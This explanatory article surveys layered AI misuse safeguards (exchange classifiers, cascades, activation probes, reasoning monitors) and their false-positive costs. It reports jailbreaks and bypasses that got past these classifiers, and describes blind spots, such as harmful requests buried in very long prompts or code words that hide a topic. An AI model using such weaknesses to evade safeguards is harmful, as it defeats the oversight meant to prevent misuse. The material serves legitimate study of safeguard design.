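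The classifier's size could matter as much as its access to the prompt. The older system scored answers with a model smaller than Haiku, whereas the exchange system used Haiku itself, which is why it needed 50% more computation. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers were more robust, so some of the improvement may come from using a more capable model. Running the same Haiku classifier on the same attacks with and without the prompt would help separate the two effects, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

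The mechanism is therefore stronger evidence for the exchange classifier than the counts are. If the key to an encoded reply is in the prompt, a scanner that can't read the prompt can't decode the reply, however well it is trained. The lower refusal rate also suggests that the new system didn't become more robust by refusing more. However, the refusal rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, and the traffic may have differed between those weeks.

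### The case for judging what the answer delivers

Another view is that a check should judge an answer by what it gives the user. One argument for this is that the prompt is a poor guide to the answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful response from any of the models.

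Guards trained on that data did much better when they could read the response. Their area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across thresholds and is 1 for a perfect guard, reached 0.885 with the response but was between 0.05 and 0.51 with the prompt alone. Guards trained on full responses reached 85% to 95% of their full-response performance after reading about a third of the response. These results are good evidence for checking responses as the model writes them. They give no reason to hide the prompt from the scanner, though, because they compare having the response with not having it.

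Prompts that look harmless can lead to harmful answers. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) tests a rule that sends an answer to review if its prompt has any severity rating above zero. The reported figures imply that the rule caught 109 of 141 harmful answers, and that only about one in eight of the answers sent to review was harmful. The 32 harmful answers it missed all followed prompts rated zero. An exchange classifier that ran only after prompts rated above zero would miss them too, so it needs to run on all traffic.

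*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) uses an eight-billion-parameter model to oversee the main one. Before the main model answers, the overseer runs up to three gates, which check the real purpose of the request, any claims of authority, and gradual escalation across the conversation. A separate fourth gate then reads the draft answer and judges "the content actually delivered, not how it is framed".

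This output gate blocks answers that give usable dangerous help, even if they present it as fiction or research. It also blocks answers that are harmful in themselves, such as phishing messages, but allows refusals and general explanations. The system follows the either-rule, so a danger verdict from any gate is enough to block.

The table shows how often different sets of gates blocked an attack before the user received anything harmful. Each column covers 50 conversations.

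| Active gates | Gradual escalation | Split-up requests | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gates before the answer | 96% | 54% | 68% |
| Output gate only | 34% | 60% | 66% |
| All four | 100% | 78% | 86% |

The output gate did relatively well on split-up requests, where the harm often became visible only when the answer combined the pieces. It made 21 of the full system's 39 blocks on that set. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 16% for split-up requests and from 14% to 32% for human-written attacks.

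But the output gate also caused most of the false positives. The full system refused 8% of 120 harmless prompts from XSTest, and removing the output gate lowered that to 2%, a difference of about seven prompts. A scanner told to judge the content can still misjudge it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* warns that response graders may need calibration for refusals, safety advice and educational explanations, which can contain alarming words without being harmful.

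Guida and colleagues developed the gates' instructions using the first conversations in each set, which probably makes the results look better than they should. On held-out conversations, split-up requests succeeded 4% of the time and human-written attacks 14%, so the advantage remained. The model that graded the results comes from the same family as the overseer and may make the same mistakes.

### Safe-completions

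OpenAI uses a similar principle to train the main model, in a method called safe-completions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes it as a feature of all GPT-5 models. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse depending on whether the prompt seemed malicious. Safe-completions training instead rewards the model for being as helpful as possible within the limits on what an answer may contain.

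*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's older model o3 gave full details when the request was worded neutrally but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 responded to the neutral version by withholding the specifics and pointing to safety standards and manufacturers' data. OpenAI's shorter account of the method, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, attributes o3's mistake to relying too much on the user's apparent intent.

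During reinforcement learning, the training system scores each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

Suppose a fully detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. A refusal also scores higher for helpfulness if it explains itself and offers a safe alternative.

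To isolate the effect of this training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. Reviewers found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

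GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so this comparison is weaker than the controlled one. The main evaluation used ordinary ChatGPT prompts on sensitive topics, so it supports judging outputs when a user's intent is ambiguous but provides little evidence about replies in code.

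### Whether the user's intent should count

A scanner can read the prompt without penalizing the answer for it. OpenAI's training does something like this, because the models that score safety and helpfulness both read the prompt along with the final answer. An exchange classifier could likewise use the conversation to work out what an answer means, then judge only what the answer gives the user. It would block "the second one, but use twice as much" after the question about poisons, but still allow safety advice after a badly worded question.

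Dispute continues over whether the user's intent should change the scanner's verdict on the same information. Anyone refused for a blunt question can ask again in neutral terms, so considering intent may penalise careless users more than determined attackers. Judging content alone avoids this, but gives a licensed fireworks technician the same partial answer as anyone else.

The argument for counting intent is strongest when the user states it outright. A general description of how car thieves work is acceptable in most conversations, but less so after the user has said they plan to steal a specific person's car. Under OpenAI's policy, if a user clearly states a plan to cause harm, the model should refuse to provide even general information that it could otherwise give.

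The two sides define a harmful answer differently. One side means an answer with dangerous content, so the prompt matters only for interpreting the text. The other means an answer likely to lead to harm, so the user's intent directly raises the probability p in the Bayesian rule. An operator should choose between these definitions before labelling training data, because an exchange classifier will learn whichever one the labels reflect.

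### Errors caused by added context

Existing guards can make worse decisions when they are given more text to read, even if that text is irrelevant and an ideal scanner would ignore it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot looks up documents to help it answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when guards read those documents too. The documents were harmless Wikipedia passages, so adding them shouldn't have changed whether the request or answer was safe.

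She et al. tested three versions of Llama Guard and two open-weight OpenAI models prompted to act as guards. They took 6,795 harmful requests, retrieved five passages for each, and collected answers from eight models. They then compared each guard's verdicts with and without the passages.

| | Checking the request | Checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
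| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% (150 hand-checked cases) |

Length doesn't seem to be the main cause, since a single passage produced most of the changes. The guard with the least stable verdicts on answers changed 12.4% of them with one passage and 15.5% with eight. For the other guards, the share rose by at most 1.5 percentage points as passages were added. The passages' relevance also had only a modest effect. When She and colleagues used random passages instead, the share of changed verdicts on answers was 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points lower for four of the five guards.

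For input checks, the harmless passages seemed to push verdicts towards "safe". The team also tested 1,569 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The guards changed about 14% of their verdicts on these requests, but about two-thirds of those changes corrected a false positive. The added text acted somewhat like a higher threshold for flagging text, whereas a linked pipeline needs a lower one after a suspicious prompt. The pattern was less clear when the guards checked answers, where 62% of 50 hand-checked changes on harmless requests made the verdict worse.

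Two simple remedies helped only slightly. Having the larger OpenAI model reason for longer reduced how often its verdicts changed by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents made all five more stable on answers, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests went from right to wrong.

These results don't directly measure the effect of letting a scanner read the conversation, because the guards always read the question when judging an answer and only the retrieved passages varied. The experiment also didn't include Anthropic's exchange classifier, whose specialised training may make it more stable. Still, long conversations contain plenty of material similar to the retrieved passages, such as pasted articles and earlier discussions of other subjects, and an attacker could add harmless text deliberately.

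Context can also cause false positives if a scanner flags a harmless answer because the prompt was harmful. In Abdulkadir's tuning experiment, the classifier seemed to mark refusals as harmful because of the requests before them.

An operator can limit both the blind spots and the missed harm by scanning each answer twice, once alone and once with the conversation, and blocking it if either scan flags it. The answer-only scan could catch a plainly dangerous reply at the end of a long, innocent chat, and the scan with the conversation could catch a coded reply. Cunningham and colleagues note that an exchange classifier can run alongside an output-only one, although they chose the simpler design. As with the earlier either-rule, false positives from both scans count, so an operator with a fixed limit on them would have to raise both thresholds, and each scan would catch less.

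Before adding a second scan, an operator can measure how much its own scanner depends on irrelevant text. With the method used by She and colleagues, the operator adds harmless passages to existing unlabelled exchanges and counts how many verdicts change. A person then needs to label only the exchanges whose verdicts changed, to find out whether the added text makes the scanner miss harm or raise fewer false alarms.

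## Escalating suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier

Anthropic's exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers it replaced, and most of its compute went to harmless exchanges about recipes, homework and code. A cascade avoids much of this computation by screening exchanges with a lightweight check and sending only the flagged ones to the stronger classifier, which needs more compute.

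### What a cascade saves and what it misses

Let c₁ be the cost of the cheap check per exchange, c₂ the cost of the stronger classifier, and e the share of exchanges that the cheap check escalates. Then:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose the stronger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, and the first check uses a third of a unit and escalates 10% of exchanges. The average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, less than half the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on everything. The first check accounts for 77% of that average. Even if it escalated nothing, the average would still be 0.33 units, so the operator can save more by reducing the compute the first check uses than by making it more selective. If the first check used almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of exchanges, the average would be about 0.055 units.

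Because a flag from the lightweight check leads to a review instead of a refusal, the operator can make that check very sensitive. If it flags 1,000 of 10,000 harmless exchanges and the stronger classifier flags 1% of those, the system refuses ten. With the lightweight check alone at the same threshold, it would refuse all 1,000.

The cascade lowers recall, as does any rule that requires both classifiers to flag an exchange. If the first classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges, even a perfect second classifier can't raise the cascade's recall above 95%, because the exchanges the first one misses never reach it. Lowering the first threshold improves recall, but it also raises the escalation rate e. Lan and colleagues found with their prompt-injection gates that catching nearly every attack can mean escalating nearly everything, which saves almost no compute.

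### Anthropic's cascade of two external classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two separate language models that both read the exchange as it grew. The stronger classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was an internal model about a third as large and a third as costly. They set the stronger classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat by itself, and the smaller one's to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's own red-teaming. About 10% of traffic went to the stronger classifier for review, as in the example above.

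The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of that saving. The team attributes a threefold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which would leave a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The compute formula gives a factor of 2.3 for the cascade, so some of the published figures are probably rounded. By either calculation, the newer classifier and its more efficient software saved at least as much compute as the cascade did.

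Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. No single jailbreak got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions. However, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty results probably understate what a skilled and well-equipped attacker could do.

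### A linear probe on the model's own activations

The cheap classifier now accounted for most of the cost, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a cheaper replacement. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each of the main model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The result z, called a logit, is the log-odds of harm. If the probe is well calibrated, a logit of 0 means a 50% probability of harm and a logit of 2 means about 88%.

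The main model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and the sum, which the team estimates at about 377,000 operations per token for a mid-sized open model. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe produces a score at every token, so a brief spike could cause a false positive. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. If one alarming word scores 8 and the 15 tokens around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which suggests the text is harmless. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1, so sustained mild suspicion counts for more than one alarming word. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 let more attacks through. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average, which gives older scores less weight,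 as the session risk score does, and stores only one number.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating those paragraphs safe. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's penalty in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's smoothed score. If a token in the opening scores −3 and a later token scores 3, the later one receives more than 99% of their combined weight. In a harmless exchange, the same formula concentrates the penalty on the tokens with the highest harm scores, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

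The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not appeared in its training data. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. That was better than the small external classifier and almost as good as Haiku 4.5. The probe performed worse when it used activations from only some of the model's layers. It also flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Chemists and biologists could therefore face more refusals than other users, even when the average refusal rate is low.

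### Why combining the probe with a classifier helps

Averaging the probe's logit with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the logits of the two external classifiers, which takes more compute. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the checks missing different attacks. They measured rank correlation, which is high when two checks rank cases in a similar order of suspicion. On jailbreak attempts, the probe and the Haiku classifier had a lower rank correlation than the two external classifiers did, although all three were trained on similar data.

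One plausible reason is that an external classifier has to interpret the text itself, while the probe draws on the main model's interpretation. A small classifier may misinterpret a coded request, but the main model has to decode it to answer, and its activations may reflect the decoded meaning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes defended better against ciphers than language models did.

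The team chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the combinations' measured results, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The team also measured correlation on attacks, but the false-positive rate depends on how often both checks flag the same harmless exchange, and that correlation could be different.

### The production system and its tests

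In Anthropic's final design, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The final decision therefore depends on both the probe and the classifier. Suppose the system blocks when the final score exceeds 0. If the probe's logit is 1, the classifier's must exceed about −1.2. If the probe's is 3, the classifier's only needs to exceed about −3.7. This works like the sliding threshold of the Bayesian rule, except that the probe scores the prompt and the answer together, so the system doesn't isolate the effect of input risk.

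In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without enforcing them. The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the final score would have led to refusals in 0.05% of all exchanges.

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

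| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-classifier cascade | Probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| Traffic escalated | None | None | About 10% | 5.5% |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
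| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The evidence on compute use is strong. The production system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the two-classifier cascade. The figures also fit the compute formula, since both cascades imply that running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic would use about 64 units on the table's scale.

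The ranking by robustness is much less certain. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about one time in nine. Anthropic also changed the test for both cascades by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with grading criteria, and shifting the rewards towards more universal attacks. The results don't suggest that the design that uses less compute is weaker, but they also don't establish that it is stronger.

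The 0.073% refusal rate for the separate classifiers is lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for that design in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the gap. Their figure comes from the first week of deployment of their own implementation of the older design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The classifiers, thresholds and traffic could all have differed from those behind the 2025 figure.

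The size of the improvement depends on the baseline: the production system's 0.05% refusal rate is 87% below the 2025 figure but only 32% below 0.073%. It is higher than the rates for the exchange classifier and the two-classifier cascade, so adding the probe reduced compute but not refusals.

### Google's probes for Gemini

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. A probe first scores each prompt using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade passes low-scoring prompts, flags high-scoring ones without further review, and sends those in between to a Gemini model instructed to classify them. This resembles the tiered gate, except that the stronger model re-examines the prompt instead of checking the answer. In Anthropic's system, even the highest-scoring exchanges go to the stronger classifier.

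A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone. The error measure weights false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. At another setting, the cascade beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The cost formula implies that Flash reviewed roughly 2% of prompts at that setting. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

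Very long prompts were a particular problem. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and the attacks hid a harmful request in similar material. The table compares ways of combining per-token scores into one verdict.

| Check | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
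| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful request. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token within a ten-token window, did well at both catching harmful requests and avoiding false alarms. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. Training another probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

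These results matter for Anthropic's probe because it also relies on a moving average. Anthropic trained its probe differently and used every layer, so it may not share the weakness. But in their comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the 1.4% figure doesn't cover attacks buried in much longer text.

The Google probe and Flash also missed different attacks. On known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. A cascade benefits from Flash's lower miss rate on these stories only if the probe is uncertain enough to escalate them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested only prompts, so the results don't show how well a probe could stop an answer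 partway. Google has since used the findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini.

### OpenAI's topic filters and reasoning monitors

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI's first stage was a fast classifier that checked only whether content was related to biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. If the content was related to biology, a reasoning model decided whether it fell into a dangerous category and should be blocked. OpenAI ran this system on user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

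A topic filter can catch a new jailbreak because it checks the subject of the text, not the attacker's technique. The jailbreak may look unlike anything in a jailbreak detector's training data, but a plainly worded answer about growing a virus is still about biology. Harmless biology homework also goes to review, so the number of reviews depends on how popular the topic is. The filter can still fail if code words hide the topic.

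In OpenAI's tests, the topic filter caught 96% of biology-related conversations, and 74% of its flags were correct. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, and 65% of its flags were correct. That set included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor's figures don't predict its performance on ordinary traffic.

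OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a version that also covers cybersecurity. For the two larger models, Sol and Terra, the first stage combines ordinary topic classifiers with classifiers that use the model's activations. If any classifier flags the content, the reasoning monitor reviews it. This is the either-rule, but a false positive does less harm here because it leads to a review instead of a refusal.

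Sol and Terra also have classifiers that monitor the model's activations for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. When one fires, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either resumes the answer or blocks it. A user whose answer passes sees only a delay. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

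The published results for GPT-5.6 also suggest how much the prompt and answer checks overlap. The first three columns below give OpenAI's recall figures on difficult examples. The last gives the two checks' combined recall, calculated by assuming their errors are independent.

| Domain | Prompt | Answer | Overall | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
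| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI doesn't define the overall figure, but it is higher than the figure for either check alone, so it presumably counts a case as caught if either check flags it. If all three figures cover the same cases, the prompt check caught about half of the harmful biology cases that the answer check missed, but only about 4% of such cases in cybersecurity. Checking the prompt as well as the answer therefore added little in cybersecurity, even though the prompt check alone caught three-quarters of the harmful cases there.

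For biology, OpenAI tries to reduce such overlap elsewhere in the pipeline by training the main model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that their errors are less correlated. It doesn't report how well this works.

OpenAI also tested its safeguards against a strong attack. Automated red-teaming found a universal jailbreak that let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 83.0% of tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when nothing blocked its answers. The model completed 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the success rate fell to 10%, and further changes brought it to zero, though only for this attack, which OpenAI had just studied and fixed.

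The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found new universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the reasoning monitor's chain of thought, the exact policy wording and the classifiers' live verdicts, none of which an ordinary attacker would have. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI built the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on the same stack.

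## False positives and what happens to a flagged user

Linking checks can lower the total number of false positives while concentrating those that remain on a small group of users. In the worked example, the linked thresholds blocked 12% of harmless requests in the high-risk tier and 0.05% in the low-risk tier. Suppose two people each send 30 harmless requests a day. Someone whose requests all land in the low-risk tier would have one blocked about every two months. A virologist whose requests all land in the high-risk tier would have three or four blocked a day, and would have a day without a block only about 2% of the time.

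False positives most affect people whose harmless work looks like an attack, such as vaccine researchers who grow dangerous pathogens and security engineers who break into systems to test their security. If a pipeline tracks session or account risk and every flag adds to the score, a false positive also makes the check on the user's next request stricter.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

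Operators publish different figures for how often their checks interfere. Refusals per request include every block, including correct ones. The flagged-session count includes every conversation with at least one block. The false-positive rate covers only harmless requests, so someone has to decide which requests were harmless before it can be measured. The table uses invented counts for one day's traffic.

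| Figure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals per request | 500 of 100,000 requests | 0.5% |
| Flagged sessions | 300 of 10,000 conversations | 3% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 485 of 99,980 | 0.49% |
| Harmless biology requests blocked | 400 of 800 | 50% |

The first and third figures are nearly equal because harmful requests are so rare. Neither reveals that half the biology questions failed.

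Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is the best-documented real case. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but with extra classifiers. At launch, these covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

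That figure counts all triggers, correct or mistaken, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's earlier production system would have refused, because the two figures use different units and Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects.

Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that session length also affects the chance of a flag. If 5% of ten-request sessions contain a flag, and flags are independent, the rate per request is about 0.5%. An autonomous coding job that makes 200 requests would then have a 64% chance of at least one flag. Real flags cluster by topic, so the chance would probably be lower for a long job on accounting software and higher for one on network software.

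Outside testers reported much higher rates, because their tests contain more science and security than ordinary traffic does. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the refusal rate was about 35%.

### What XSTest and WildChat can show

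XSTest is good at showing whether a check overreacts to alarming words, as with the judo question about choking an opponent, but its 250 harmless prompts are too few to confirm that an operator has met a false-positive limit of 0.1%. The tiered gate built on Jev refused ten of them, a false-positive rate of 4% with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%. Even a check that refuses none of them could have a true rate of about 1% on prompts of this kind.

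The prompts are also deliberately difficult, so a 4% refusal rate on XSTest doesn't mean a check would refuse 4% of ordinary traffic. They are short questions in everyday language, which don't represent the work of a virologist or a penetration tester (someone hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses).

WildChat is large enough to measure a rate of 0.1% and much closer to everyday use. The refusal rate on WildChat counts refusals of any harmful conversations in the logs, so it slightly overstates the false positive rate. A more serious problem is that the average can hide a high refusal rate in one subject. If 0.5% of the conversations were about laboratory biology, a classifier could refuse a fifth of them, refuse nothing else, and still meet a 0.1% limit. WildChat may also contain little of the long coding work that Fable 5 does for many of its users.

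An operator who wants to know how a check treats biologists needs to test it on harmless requests from biologists and measure the refusal rate for that group separately. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a rate for Fable 5.

### The safety margin around Fable 5

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also argued that harmful and beneficial research can be hard to tell apart. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom.

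A classifier with a safety margin blocks requests that its designers consider probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for using a wide margin: it catches harmful requests whose risk the classifier slightly underestimates, and it limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve.

Suppose a classifier scores clearly harmful requests at 0.9, ambiguous ones at 0.6 and probably harmless ones at 0.4. With a blocking threshold of 0.7, an attacker who finds a rewording that lowers scores by 0.3 can get a clearly harmful request through. A threshold of 0.35 would still block that request, which is the kind the operator most wants to stop, though the same rewording would get an ambiguous request through. The lower threshold would also block the probably harmless requests, since they score 0.4.

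Anthropic set a much wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and users noticed immediately. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that customers were getting refusals for harmless questions. Silicon Canals reported that the model couldn't explain what a prion is without a downgrade. The developer Osmani also got a downgrade with a statistics calculator for clinical trials, though he thought the purpose of the safeguards was reasonable. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

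These anecdotes can't establish an error rate, but they show that errors occur on topics far from weapons research. Anthropic argues that narrower classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That is a good argument for the many users who mainly write or program, but a weaker one for biologists, although a biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 was at least no worse off than before the launch.

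Anthropic's decision to hide one set of safeguards is harder to defend. These safeguards limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, and at first users couldn't see when they took effect. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly and produce very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

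Telling users about a flag may conflict with keeping flags rare. But a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one, because the user can't reword the request, complain, or know to distrust the answer. Users also had no way to check the claim that the hidden safeguards rarely made mistakes.

### Retraining the cyber and biology classifiers

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone three days after the launch.

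Anthropic then trained a new classifier and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *False Positives*, an article on developers' complaints, describes a downgrade after a request to look for unused lines of code. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, could set off the classifier.

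On security grounds alone, the stricter classifier looks hard to justify. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass had given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the government lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic had worked with it on the fix, and for most users a stricter classifier was better than no access.

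In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's constitution, which sets out the rules for separating allowed from restricted content. Anthropic consulted experts, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. It reports that biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often in its own testing. Users could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

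An 85% reduction is relative, so it doesn't show what share of harmless requests the classifier still blocks. If it had blocked 90% of harmless biology requests before, it would now block 13.5%, and if it had blocked 20%, it would now block 3%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports the 85% reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group than all biology fallbacks, so researchers in the life sciences may have seen a much smaller improvement.

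Raising a classifier's threshold also reduces false positives, so a reduction alone doesn't show that the classifier has improved. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it checked that the new version still generally catches dual-use requests. But it gives no recall figures for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better discrimination rather than a higher threshold.

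Anthropic describes the new cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1, the September release, as blocking 60% fewer false positives. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it says they cause about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. Security engineers benefit either way, but not all of the drop comes from the safeguards making fewer mistakes.

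People also disagree about what a false positive is. Anthropic uses the term for flags on content outside the scope of its rules. Dual-use virology is within that scope, so the classifier works as intended when it blocks a vaccine researcher. The researcher, whose request was harmless, will still call the block a mistake. An operator can therefore report very few false positives while blocking most of the legitimate work in a field.

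### Looser safeguards on Opus 5

Anthropic's July release of Claude Opus 5 suggests that Fable 5's problem was partly that its safeguards were stricter than necessary. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5, like Anthropic's earlier production system, uses a probe that passes flagged content to a second model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5. This figure is separate from the one for biology.

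The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of tasks that triggered the classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, while measures of robustness to attack changed little. He asks why Anthropic couldn't apply the same improvement to Fable.

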